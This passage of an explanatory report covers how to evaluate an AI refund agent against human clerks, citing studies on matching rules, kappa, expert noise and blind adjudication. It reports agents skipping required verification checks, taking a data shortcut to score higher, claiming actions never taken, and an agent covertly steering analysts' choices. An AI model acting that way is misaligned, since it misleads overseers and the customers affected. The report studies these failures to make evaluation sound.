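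*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) calls an agent's score against a single recorded route a lower bound on its true success rate, and cites a web agent whose success rate rose from 12% to 36% when its developers ran it live. *UItron* (2025) also found that the same models did better live than against recordings of Chinese phone apps, and attributes this to a live agent's room to explore and recover. For example, an agent that opens the wrong menu and goes back fails the recorded test but can still finish the task live.

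The "lower bound" is not dependable, though. On the 16 MobiBench tasks with the most crowded screens, the agent's success rate was 17% according to the judges, 29% under single-route matching and 48% under the lenient rule. Im and colleagues attribute the lenient rule's high score to the test moving the agent to the next screen of the recorded route after each accepted action. That route was usually the shortest, so an agent that had chosen a longer one never had to finish it. Sixteen tasks is a small sample, but a shadow test has the same flaw if it asks for the next action at each point in the clerk's history.

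Strict matching can also rank agents in the wrong order. In *GUI-Libra*'s tests, the model Qwen3-VL-32B matched 47.6% of recorded web steps, and a system built on GPT-4.1 matched 40.1%. On live websites, the GPT-4.1 system completed slightly more tasks, 29.7% against 26.8%. Lu and colleagues' finding that recorded scores predict live success poorly also held for a second set of phone tasks, with an R² of 0.398. However, *OpenCUA* (2025) reports a clear positive correlation between recorded and live scores for agents that operate computers. Its 100 recorded tasks list several acceptable actions for each step, so the result supports recorded tests with lenient matching more than those with exact matching.

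Some mismatches are real mistakes, however. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compares two web agents with a person's recorded route. One chose its actions step by step and matched 82% of the person's steps. The other wrote its whole plan in advance and matched 58%. In one task that called for walking directions, the second agent's plan never switched the map to travel on foot. Under a rule that accepted every detour, this mistake would also have counted as a match.

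Most refund cases take far fewer steps than a phone task and offer fewer routes, so the gap between strict and lenient scores will probably be smaller. A shop can avoid most of this gap by matching on the final decision and the write actions, including their details. Lookups are better judged against the checks the policy requires than against the clerk's route.

### Escalation as a decision of its own

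An agent can approve a refund, refuse it or escalate the case to a person. Leaving out escalated cases because the agent gave no answer can inflate the agreement rate. Suppose an agent escalates 40 cases out of 100 and matches the clerk on 57 of the other 60. Its agreement rate is 95% without the escalated cases. The clerk escalated only 5 of those 40 and settled the rest herself, so the rate is 62% when escalation counts as a third possible decision.

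The agent may escalate a case that the clerk settled, or settle a case that the clerk thought a manager should see. The shop should count these separately, because a needless escalation takes a few minutes of someone's time, while a missed one may do much more harm. It should also record why the clerk escalated. She may have known the answer but lacked permission to pay more than €100. If the agent has a different limit, the two will disagree about escalation even when they agree about the customer. The shop can solve this by asking both for a recommendation along with any escalation.

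A request for more information needs a label too. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which someone wrongly blames an agent's finished work for a later problem. The agent can't access the facts that would settle the matter, so the right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. At the refund desk, an agent that asks for a photograph of the kettle has neither approved nor refused the refund. If the clerk phoned the customer to ask what the fault looked like, the clerk and the agent made much the same choice by different means.

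The labels used to compare proposals with expert decisions must not overlap. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested language models on written business procedures. One procedure, for customer service, ended each case as "resolved" or "escalated". It listed the conditions for escalation first, so models chose "escalated" before considering whether they had resolved the case. In pilot runs, models scored 14 points lower when given one step at a time than when given the whole procedure. Putting "resolved" first cut the gap to 4 points.

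### The agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The agreement rate is easy to explain, but it can look impressive when one answer is much more common than the others.

Suppose the staff approve 90% of refund requests, the agent also approves 90%, and they agree on 90% of cases. Out of 100 requests, both approve 85 and both refuse 5. The agent approves 5 of the 10 requests that the staff refuse, and refuses 5 of the 90 that they approve. An agent that approved every request without reading it would also agree with the staff on 90% of cases.

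Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this by asking how often the two would agree if their decisions were unrelated. Both would approve in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both would refuse in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the two actually achieved:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

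A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The agent that approves everything scores 0, because its actual agreement and its chance agreement are both 90%.

The same thing happens between people. Two reviewers checked whether each of Mao and colleagues' tasks was fit for release and agreed on 340 of 365 decisions (93.2%). Their kappa was only 0.64, which implies that about 81% agreement would be expected by chance.

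Kappa's own weakness is that it depends on the mix of cases. If the staff and the agent each approved half of all requests and still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80, compared with 0.44 in the example above. A shop therefore can't use kappa to compare an agent's performance on a queue of routine refunds with its performance on a queue of disputes. When refusals are rare, a few cases can also change kappa a lot. If the agent in the example had gotten one of its 5 mistaken approvals and one of its 5 mistaken refusals right, agreement would rise only from 90% to 92%, but kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.56.

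It is therefore best to publish the four counts behind both figures (85, 5, 5 and 5), so that readers can see how the agent handled the refusals. Readers also need the expert baseline, since 90% agreement is a better result if two clerks agree with each other on only 88% of cases.

### Weighting mismatches by consequence

Neither figure reflects how serious a mismatch would have been. The table compares two hypothetical agents that each handle 1,000 refund cases and disagree with the staff on 100 of them. It assumes that an adjudicator found the staff right in every disagreement, and it gives each kind of mistake an invented weight, with a needless escalation counting as 1.

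| Kind of mistake | What the agent would have done | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approval | Refunded the wrong person | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrongful approval | Refunded a claim that the policy excludes | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrongful refusal | Refused a valid claim | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| Missed escalation | Settled a case that needed a manager | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Needless escalation | Passed on a routine case | 1 | 60 | 10 |
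| Wrong detail | Got the amount wrong by a few euros | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| **Mismatches** | | | **100** | **100** |
| **Weighted total** | | | **340** | **920** |

Both agents have an agreement rate of 90%, but B's mistakes would do almost three times as much damage. B has 700 points for wrongful approvals against A's 100, but only 80 for wrongful refusals against A's 160. A shop that looked only at the weighted total would miss that A turns away twice as many customers with valid claims. Wrongful refusals are also harder to find later, because a refund paid in error appears in the accounts, while some customers give up after a refusal.

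The weights depend on the work. When a hospital decides whom to admit, turning away a patient who needs treatment is usually far worse than admitting one who doesn't. The people who own the process should set the weights before they see any results, because choosing them afterwards can make almost any agent look good.

With these weights, a single total also lets 50 fewer needless escalations make up for one payment to the wrong person, and few managers would accept that trade. Cao and colleagues instead give a run no credit if it contains any violation, however small, though they suggest weighting violations by risk as a future improvement. A shop can combine the two methods by setting a hard limit for the few mistakes it could not tolerate and using weights for everything else.

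### Right answers without the required checks

An airline lets customers cancel a booking within 24 hours of making it. A customer writes that she booked this morning and wants to cancel. A clerk looks up the booking, sees this morning's date and cancels. An agent cancels too, but without checking the booking. The decision, the action and the resulting state all match, but the agent would also have cancelled for a customer who lied about when she booked.

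*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study used software that turns a written airline policy into short programs, one for each rule about changing a booking. After a run, a detector executes the matching program for every change the agent made. Whenever the program needs a fact, such as the booking date, the detector searches the earlier part of the log for a lookup that returned it. Any lookup that returned the fact counts, but a statement from the customer does not. If the detector finds no such lookup and the final state is still correct, the run is a near miss.

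Six models each went through 50 simulated airline tasks four times. Among the runs in which the agent changed a booking, 8% to 17% were near misses, depending on the model. The most common failure was moving a customer to a flight without first checking its status. Rabinovich and colleagues also describe a booking assistant for a clinic whose prices depend on membership. When a customer mentioned being a Gold member, nearly every model calculated the payment without checking the membership.

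The detector needs checking. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of all runs. The search program that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote agreed with those labels in every case. A program that GPT-5.1-Codex wrote for the same job flagged 17% to 20%, mostly because it failed to find lookups that were in the log.

Schabert and Peters found a much larger problem when models had to verify a company before accepting it as a customer. This was one of 12 areas of business for which they gave four models written procedures. Depending on the model, 31% to 49% of its correct answers in this area came without the prescribed checks. Schabert and Peters write in their introduction that the models had not run any of the verification tools, but their formal measure is looser and counts any run that called fewer than half of the expected tools. Company verification was an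 extreme case, since correct answers without the prescribed checks made up only 2.1% to 4.5% of runs across all 12 areas.

When Schabert and Peters made the model report on each step of the procedure before showing it the next, the share in company verification fell to between 0% and 8%. The effect on correct answers was mixed. Kimi K2.5 went from 71 correct answers out of 90 to 54, but the number backed by checks rose from 37 to 54. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 73 to 35, and the number backed by checks barely changed, from 37 to 35. An ordinary agreement rate would have shown only a decline in both cases.

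An agent can score higher by taking a shortcut than by following the procedure. In a warehouse task that Schabert and Peters excluded from their main results, a barcode tool gave the wrong result in 41% of cases. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 45% when it followed the procedure and used the tool. When it was given the whole procedure, it scored 57% by reading the barcode result from a column in the case data instead.

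Cao and colleagues used a wider definition of a faulty process, which also covers misstating the policy, inventing facts, claiming actions that were never taken, and ignoring the customer's wishes or questions. On τ-bench, 27% to 78% of the successful runs contained at least one such fault. Excluding these runs also changed the ranking of the models. On the shop tasks, Mistral Large 3 originally succeeded more often than Kimi K2 Thinking, by 68% to 61%, but Kimi led by 27% to 16% after the exclusion. These results call for caution because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested. The researchers read all 131 faulty successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 95% of them, but this check could not reveal faults that GPT-5 had missed.

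A shadow test is good for catching skipped checks because the agent's lookups are usually real, even though its write actions are blocked. For each write action, the shop can list the facts the policy requires, search the agent's log for them, and report the share of matching cases in which the agent had obtained them. The shop should use the policy as the standard rather than the clerk's log, because a clerk who took the booking herself that morning may already know the date and cancel without looking anything up.

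## How reliable is the expert's decision as a yardstick?

An agreement rate is measured against the clerk's decision, but another clerk might have decided the same case differently, and so might the same clerk on another day. An agent could agree with the clerk on every case only by copying her mistakes and habits along with her good decisions, so 100% agreement is the wrong target. A better comparison is how often another experienced clerk agrees with her.

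### Noise in professional judgement

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected much of the evidence on this in their book *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation between judgements of the same problem, whereas bias pushes judgements in the same direction. An organisation can measure noise with an audit in which several professionals judge the same cases independently. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two prices, for example $9,500 from one underwriter and $16,700 from the other. The median difference was 43% among the company's claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost.

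The book also discusses an experiment in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The judges unanimously chose prison in only three cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and two judges sentencing the same offender differed by 3.8 years on average. About half of the variance arose because some judges were harsher overall, and the rest because judges reacted differently to particular cases. A shop can find the first kind of noise in its own records, since a clerk who approves 95% of randomly assigned requests stands out from one who approves 85%. The second kind is harder to see, because two clerks can both approve 90% of requests and still disagree about which ones.

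People also disagree with themselves. A 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article by Kahneman and three other co-authors, also called *Noise*, reports that when software developers estimated the time needed for the same task on two different days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.61.

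Setting a price, a criminal sentence or a time estimate leaves more room for judgement than applying a policy with a 30-day limit. Clerks will probably agree more often than underwriters where the policy settles the matter, and less often where it leaves the decision to their discretion. A shop therefore has to measure its own agreement rate rather than borrow a figure from another profession.

### Two physicians, one record

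*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a large study of everyday medical work at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. It studied AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check the clinician's records during a visit. The tool shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow mark for moderate concerns, and a red alert for serious ones. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert.

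To find out whether the tool reduced errors, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits on five-point scales without knowing which clinicians had used it. A rating of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits. Their kappa for whether the clinician had made an error was only 0.26 for taking the history and examining the patient, 0.29 for the choice of tests, 0.23 for the diagnosis and 0.22 for the treatment. The physicians found treatment errors in roughly half of the visits, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance. A kappa of 0.22 therefore means they agreed on about 61% of visits.

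In about a third of visits, the two treatment ratings were at least two points apart, so the physicians disagreed about more than where to draw the line between a 2 and a 3. This happened even though they had received training and an example of every rating on each scale. But they saw only the written record, and only 29 of the 108 physicians came from Kenya, so colleagues at one clinic might agree more often. They were also rating someone else's decision, which makes the figures more relevant to adjudicators than to staff who decide cases themselves.

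One physician's judgment of a single visit is weak evidence with this much noise, but much of the noise averages out over thousands of visits. The raters still found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool (95% confidence interval 7% to 18%). A shop can likewise compare two agents against inconsistent clerks if it has enough cases and the inconsistencies don't favour either agent.

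### Measuring the expert baseline

To measure the expert baseline, the shop has a second clerk decide a random sample of its shadow cases. The second clerk works from the same record and policy as the first but sees neither the first clerk's decision nor the agent's proposal. The shop then compares the two clerks' decisions using the same matching rule it uses to compare the clerk with the agent. Korom and colleagues had about a quarter of their rated visits rated twice. If two clerks agree on 88% of 200 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way, compared with about 9 points for 50 cases.

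A careless measurement can make the baseline too low, which makes the agent look better than it is. If the first clerk telephoned the customer and the second has only the written message, some of their disagreements come from this difference in information rather than from judgment. The shop can give the second clerk the notes of the call, without the outcome, or leave such cases out of both comparisons. It should also pair clerks at random, because always matching the most lenient clerk with the strictest would make the baseline unusually low. Giving some clerks their own cases again after a few weeks shows how much of the disagreement comes from individual inconsistency.

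A simple model shows how to read the result. Suppose every request has one right answer, either a refund or a refusal, and each clerk finds it 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to her colleagues'. Two clerks agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

An agent that is always right agrees with a clerk on 90% of cases, since it disagrees only when she is wrong. A colleague would agree with her on 82%. Agreement well above 90% would suggest that the agent shares the clerk's mistakes. If the baseline agreement between colleagues is *b*, a flawless agent's expected agreement is (1 + √(2*b* − 1)) / 2.

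Real clerks' mistakes are correlated. Two clerks who learned the job from the same supervisor may misread the same clause and so agree on the wrong decision. A high baseline rate of agreement between clerks therefore shows that they are consistent, but doesn't establish that they are accurate. An agent that reaches this baseline may also make worse mistakes than a clerk would. Two clerks might differ mostly over borderline claims, while the agent might send money to the wrong person.

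### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this kind of comparison into a statistical procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They designed it for researchers who want a language model to replace the people who label their data. It requires at least three human annotators and tests whether the model agrees with the group about as well as its individual members do. At the refund desk, with clerks A, B and C, it would work like this:

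1. Leave out clerk A and use B and C as the reference.
2. On each case, score A by the share of the reference clerks whose decision she matches, which is 0, ½ or 1. Score the agent in the same way.
3. Give the case to whichever of the two scored higher. A tie counts as a win for both.
4. Test whether the agent's share of wins is less than a chosen margin, ε, below A's share. The margin allows for the model being cheaper than people, and the researchers suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts.
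5. Repeat the test with B left out and then with C left out, and correct the results for having run several tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of clerks for whom the agent passed the test. The agent passes overall if this is at least half.

Suppose the three clerks and the agent each decide whether to grant a refund for the same 100 requests. The agent alone differs from the other three in 15 cases, clerk A in 10, B in 9 and C in 1. In the remaining 65 cases, all four agree or they split two against two, so every comparison is a tie.

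| Clerk left out | Agent's wins, including ties | Clerk's wins, including ties | Gap | Passes with ε = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 90 | 5 points | Yes |
| B | 85 | 91 | 6 points | Yes |
| C | 85 | 99 | 14 points | No |

C's gap is also below 20 points, but 100 cases are too few to rule out a true gap of 20. The agent still passes overall, with a winning rate of two thirds, although it agreed with the others less than any clerk did.

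The result depends heavily on the margin, ε. With a margin of zero, this agent would fail against all three clerks. A margin of 20 points may be reasonable for labelling research data, but it is generous for an agent that pays out money. The shop should choose the margin before seeing the results. The test also counts every mismatch equally, and an agent scores better if it shares a mistake that most of the clerks make.

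### Why pooled answers flatter a model

When several clerks have decided the same cases, an evaluator can combine their decisions into a majority answer and report how often the agent matches it. That figure is not comparable with how often individual clerks agree with each other.

Suppose each clerk is right on 80% of refund-or-refuse cases, again independently. Two clerks agree on 68% of them. The majority of three clerks is right on about 90%, because the other two usually outvote a clerk who is wrong. An agent that is right on only 75% matches this majority on about 70% of cases. It is less accurate than any of the clerks, yet it agrees with the majority more often than two clerks agree with each other. The fair comparison is with a fourth clerk, who would match the same majority on about 74%.

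*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in studies that used language models to judge software. In one study, nine computer science students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code, and the original researchers identified Mistral Large as the commercial model that best imitated the students. The 2026 paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

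| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| The students with each other | 0.23 |
| The model with the median of all nine students | 0.28 |
| Each student with the median of the other eight | 0.40 |

On the first two figures, the model appears to beat the students. In the third, the students also have the advantage of being scored against a pooled target, and the model falls behind. With only 124 pieces of code, this gap could be due to chance, but the best model from each original study scored below the held-out person in all nine comparisons, which also covered summaries of code and programmers' notes about their changes. When the researchers compared raters in pairs instead of pooling their ratings, people again led in all nine, and only the readability gap was small enough to be due to chance.

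Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did no better overall than the older ones. But two systems that combine ratings from several model-based judges matched the human baseline on readability, so a model can still do well under the corrected comparison.

Concentrating on disputed cases also makes the human baseline misleadingly low, because choosing cases on which people disagreed guarantees that those people will show low agreement. He et al. looked at code summaries on which all three human raters had given different scores for content. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled score was 0.43 higher than the human baseline. But when they put one of the human raters in the model's place and used the other two to choose the disputed summaries, that rater had a similar lead of 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. To study difficult cases, a shop should have one group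 of clerks identify them and another group provide the baseline.

A model can still agree with experts more than they agree with each other. At Penda, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 rated the same visits as the physicians. Their kappas with the physicians on history errors were 0.28 and 0.31, compared with 0.26 between two physicians. Korom and colleagues compared the models with those physicians instead of with a pooled score, so pooling doesn't explain the result. As with the flawless agent above, this can happen when the model rates consistently and the experts don't.

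### Why the expert must decide without seeing the proposal

The expert baseline is useful only if the experts decide independently of the agent and of each other. The Penda study shows how much can change when staff see a tool's output, because it compared 57 clinicians who saw AI Consult's alerts with 49 who did not. For the comparison group of 49, the tool ran in shadow mode, checking every visit and recording its responses without showing them to the clinicians.

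Korom and colleagues tracked how many visits ended with a red alert still unresolved. At first the figure was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for a comparison group whose alerts were hidden, so the first group was often missing or ignoring them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The figure fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

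The independent ratings suggest that the alerts usually had some basis. Across both groups, physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits whose final diagnosis check was red, 35% of those where it was yellow and 21% of those where it was green. For the choice of tests, however, the colours had no clear relation to the error rate.

Hiding the output can also put patients at risk. Staff filed five patient safety reports in the comparison group. In three of these cases, the tool had raised red alerts that might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. Where mistakes can be fatal, someone outside the treating team could watch the hidden output, intervene when it indicates immediate danger, and exclude those cases from the comparison.

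Experience only partly protects experts from being influenced. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professional mammography readers interpreted cases with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled caught fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. In another study, manipulated asking prices swayed estate agents as much as they swayed undergraduates. The agents largely denied being influenced, while the students admitted it.

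### Anthropic's randomised trial

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that when experts work with AI, the agent does the coding and calculations while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial with 50 analysts who specialised in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Each analyst used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it.

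The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them, the analysts had to choose:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs;
- whether to compare farms by adjusting their levels of productivity or by difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time;
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme;
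- whether to weight farms by production or count each one equally.

The final recommendation was a fifth decision. For each analyst and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know that the agent's preference had been assigned.

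On the four analytical choices, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, adds that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position, and that many analysts probably had no view of their own at that point. Even analysts who had already taken a side changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed.

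The assigned preference had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, raising an option's popularity by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, however, the preferences assigned for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent could therefore affect the conclusion through the steps leading up to it.

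When they explained their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as the others, and nobody suspected that the agent's positions had been assigned.

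The trial was limited to a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to agriculture, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Lasser (2026) also points out in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* that the task was fairly low-stakes and neutral in its values, and suspects that people are harder to sway on matters they care about. An agent instructed to argue for one side may also be more persuasive than an ordinary one. Ordinary agents have preferences too, though. When the trial's agent had no assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

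Following the agent was not a mistake in this trial, because both options were defensible, and working with it may have improved the analyses in other ways. According to the Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (凤凰网, 2026), 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. A decision that an expert makes alone is independent, but it may well be worse.

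### What this means for agreement rates from review mode

If the trial had been scored as a review-mode test, the agent would have had an 86% agreement rate on the analytical choices. But its positions were chosen by coin flip, so analysts deciding independently would have matched it only about half the time. A high agreement rate in review mode can therefore reflect the agent's influence on the reviewer, even when its choices are no better than the alternatives.

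The effect won't always be this large. The customer-support operators in Borovkov and colleagues' study accepted only 51% of the messages their agent proposed. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that among 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science assessment, those with more expertise more often broke the task down and scrutinised the agent's output, even though they completed less of the assessment. But scrutiny works best against invalid work. As KIberblick notes, a reviewer looking for errors won't notice influence on a choice between two acceptable options, because neither is wrong.

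Review mode is therefore especially bad at revealing legitimate alternatives. Suppose the policy allows either a repair or a refund for the kettle, and the clerk would have chosen the refund. If she sees a proposed repair and approves it as reasonable, the log records agreement. Review mode can also inflate the expert baseline, since two clerks who see the same proposal may agree with each other only because both followed it.

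Asking reviewers whether the agent influenced them probably won't fix this, because few analysts in the trial mentioned being influenced. A shop can measure the influence directly by hiding the proposal in a random sample of review-mode cases until the clerk has recorded her own decision. If clerks match the agent on 92% of cases when they see its proposal first and on 80% when they don't, showing the proposal raises agreement by 12 percentage points. The trial's 36-point gap can't replace this measurement, because an hour of conversation with an agent is very different from a quick look at a proposed refund.

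Once staff have worked with an agent for some time, hiding its proposals may not make their decisions fully independent again. At Penda, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the comparison group. The clinicians had learned to avoid alerts before they appeared. One of them described a "ripple effect" on the notes of colleagues without the tool. It is therefore safest to measure the expert baseline before review mode begins. After that, the shop can keep a few clerks away from the agent, although they may still pick up habits that their colleagues learned from it.

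## How should disagreements be reviewed, and what have reviews found?

Adjudicators who judge whether the agent or the clerk made the better choice can be as inconsistent as the physicians who rated visits at Penda Health. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites an audit in which three academic urologists read transcripts of 124 consultations and judged which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Although they used the same guidelines, they agreed so little that the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist served as the reference. No review procedure can remove this inconsistency, but a good one avoids adding bias.

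### What adjudicators should see

An adjudicator should not have decided the case or helped to build the agent, and she should reach her own decision before she sees anyone else's. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of software that matches patients to clinical trials, a clinician read the patient's chart and the trial's criteria, recorded a verdict, and only then saw two explanations to compare. At the refund desk, this order would give the shop another independent decision on each case and make a persuasive explanation less likely to sway the adjudicator.

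She then sees the two choices as "A" and "B", in random order, without knowing which is the agent's. Knowing or guessing the source affects even experts' ratings. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians guessed about as well as chance whether an expert or an AI had written a piece of advice, yet they rated advice higher when they believed it came from an expert. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants who could see the source rated expert advice 0.28 points above AI advice on a seven-point scale. When the source was hidden, AI advice scored slightly higher, though the difference could have been due to chance. Both studies found a bias towards people, but colleagues who have spent months building an agent may favour the agent instead.

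Reviewers may still be able to tell the clerk from the agent with the names removed if the clerk writes "ok refund, see phone note" and the agent writes four tidy paragraphs. Someone should put both choices into the same form, with the decision, the write actions and their details, and a one-line reason. In the trial-matching study, a language model rewrote every explanation in a common prose style for the model-based judges, with instructions to preserve the content. Anyone who does this should check that the rewriting hasn't improved a weak reason or dropped a good one.

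Asking adjudicators to guess the source shows whether the blinding worked. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), 32 clinicians each tried to identify the AI-generated report in five pairs of medical case reports. Twenty-six of them (81%) were right at most three times, the share expected from guessing. The total number of correct guesses across the 160 pairs would be a more sensitive check, because a clinician who is right three times out of five may still have noticed a difference.

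The adjudicator should also see the record as it stood at the time of the decision, without the outcome. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases of complications under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the patient's injury was mild and reversible or severe and permanent. Experienced anaesthesiologists were about 30% more likely to judge the same care substandard when the outcome was severe. Refusing a refund will likewise look worse to an adjudicator who knows that the customer later complained to a newspaper.

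Cases in which the clerk and the agent had different information are harder to review. An adjudicator who reads the notes of a telephone call may blame the agent for ignoring facts it never had, but telling her which side had the notes reveals which side was the clerk. Before the review, a coordinator who gives no scores can compare the two logs, set aside any case in which the missing information could have changed the decision, and count it as a false disagreement.

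### Separate scores before any discussion

Adjudicators should score each choice separately, because a vote for the better one doesn't show whether both were good or both were bad. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* also recommends that adjudicators give their first scores without seeing each other's, and that the team decide in advance how to resolve differences. A common arrangement is two adjudicators for every case and a third when their scores are far apart.

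Discussion raises agreement between reviewers. In *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, it raised average agreement from 45% to 88%. The researchers credit this to people correcting mistakes and misreadings, and say that genuine disagreements survived. The change can be large for the cases that matter most. In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a review of patient records from 21 English general practices, two reviewers working separately both found a missed opportunity in only 35 of the 207 consultations where at least one of them did (17%). In joint review, they agreed on 89 of 105 (85%). Their overall agreement when working separately was still 79%, because most consultations contained no missed opportunity.

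Higher agreement after a discussion doesn't prove that the answer is better, because one adjudicator may have deferred to the other. In reviews of hospital records, discussion has greatly improved agreement between the two physicians in a pair but barely improved agreement between different pairs. The shop should therefore keep the original scores and publish agreement before and after discussion. It can also give some cases to a new group. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), six new experts rated 60 comparisons of treatment plans without seeing the first group's ratings.

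Reviewers will still disagree on some cases. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, two adjudicators judged some of the same passages, and their agreement was low. The paper recommends treating adjudicators' judgements as another view of the data rather than as the truth. Forcing a verdict would also discard useful information, since lasting disagreement may mean that the policy allows both choices or does not settle the matter.

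### Why reviewing only disagreements misleads

If reviewers check only the disagreements, they miss any errors that the agent and the clerk share. Using the results to revise the agreement rate then makes the agent look better than it is.

Medical statisticians know the second mistake as discrepant resolution. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, warns against it in its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests. In its worked example, a laboratory compares a new test with an older, imperfect one on 220 people. The two agree on 211. The laboratory then checks the nine disagreements with a reliable reference test, which supports the new test in eight of them. It is tempting to count those eight as agreements:

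| Measure | People | Share of 220 |
|---|---|---|
| The new and old tests agree | 211 | 95.9% |
| "Agreement" after resolving only the disagreements | 219 | 99.5% |
| The new test is actually right | 212 | 96.4% |

The revised figure is too high because nobody rechecked the 211 people on whom the tests agreed, and both tests were wrong for seven of them. Rechecking only the disagreements can turn them into agreements but never the reverse, so the figure can't fall. Even settling the nine disagreements by coin flip would raise it to about 98% on average. According to the FDA, checking the disagreements with a reference test can show which of the two tests is right more often, but not by how much. At a refund desk, even that conclusion depends on the adjudicators, who can be wrong.

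Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, revised their figures in this way. They had two language models check news summaries for unsupported claims and compared the results with existing human labels. Two of the researchers then re-examined cases in which the three verdicts differed, using the models' reasons, and the team took every unanimous verdict as correct. If the two researchers could not settle a case, it was decided by a majority of five votes, including one from each of the two models under test. The models' measured accuracy rose by 2.3 to 8.5 percentage points. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but the procedure favoured the models in several ways, so the size of the gain means little. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) also replaced labels only on the cases its human reviewer had examined, but it calls the result a sensitivity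 analysis, "not a new accuracy".

Showing adjudicators the other side's arguments adds to the problem. In the trial-matching study, a panel of five model-based judges supplied the reference labels, and the clinician's blind verdicts matched them in 17 of 32 cases. The clinician then reviewed the 15 mismatches again, this time with the panel's verdicts and reasoning, and switched to the panel's verdict in four, called ten ambiguous and kept the original verdict in one. Agreement rose from 53% to 81% if each ambiguous case counts as half an agreement, and to 97% if it counts as a full one.

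Many of those cases probably were ambiguous. The clinician had often ruled a patient out because the chart didn't mention a requirement, whereas the panel assumed that staff could check it at the screening visit. But the later figures measure how often the clinician found the panel's answer acceptable after reading its argument. Nobody tested the 17 agreements by presenting arguments against them. The researchers acknowledge that this was not a second blind review, and anyone who reports such a figure should also report the blind one.

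### Sampling and weighting

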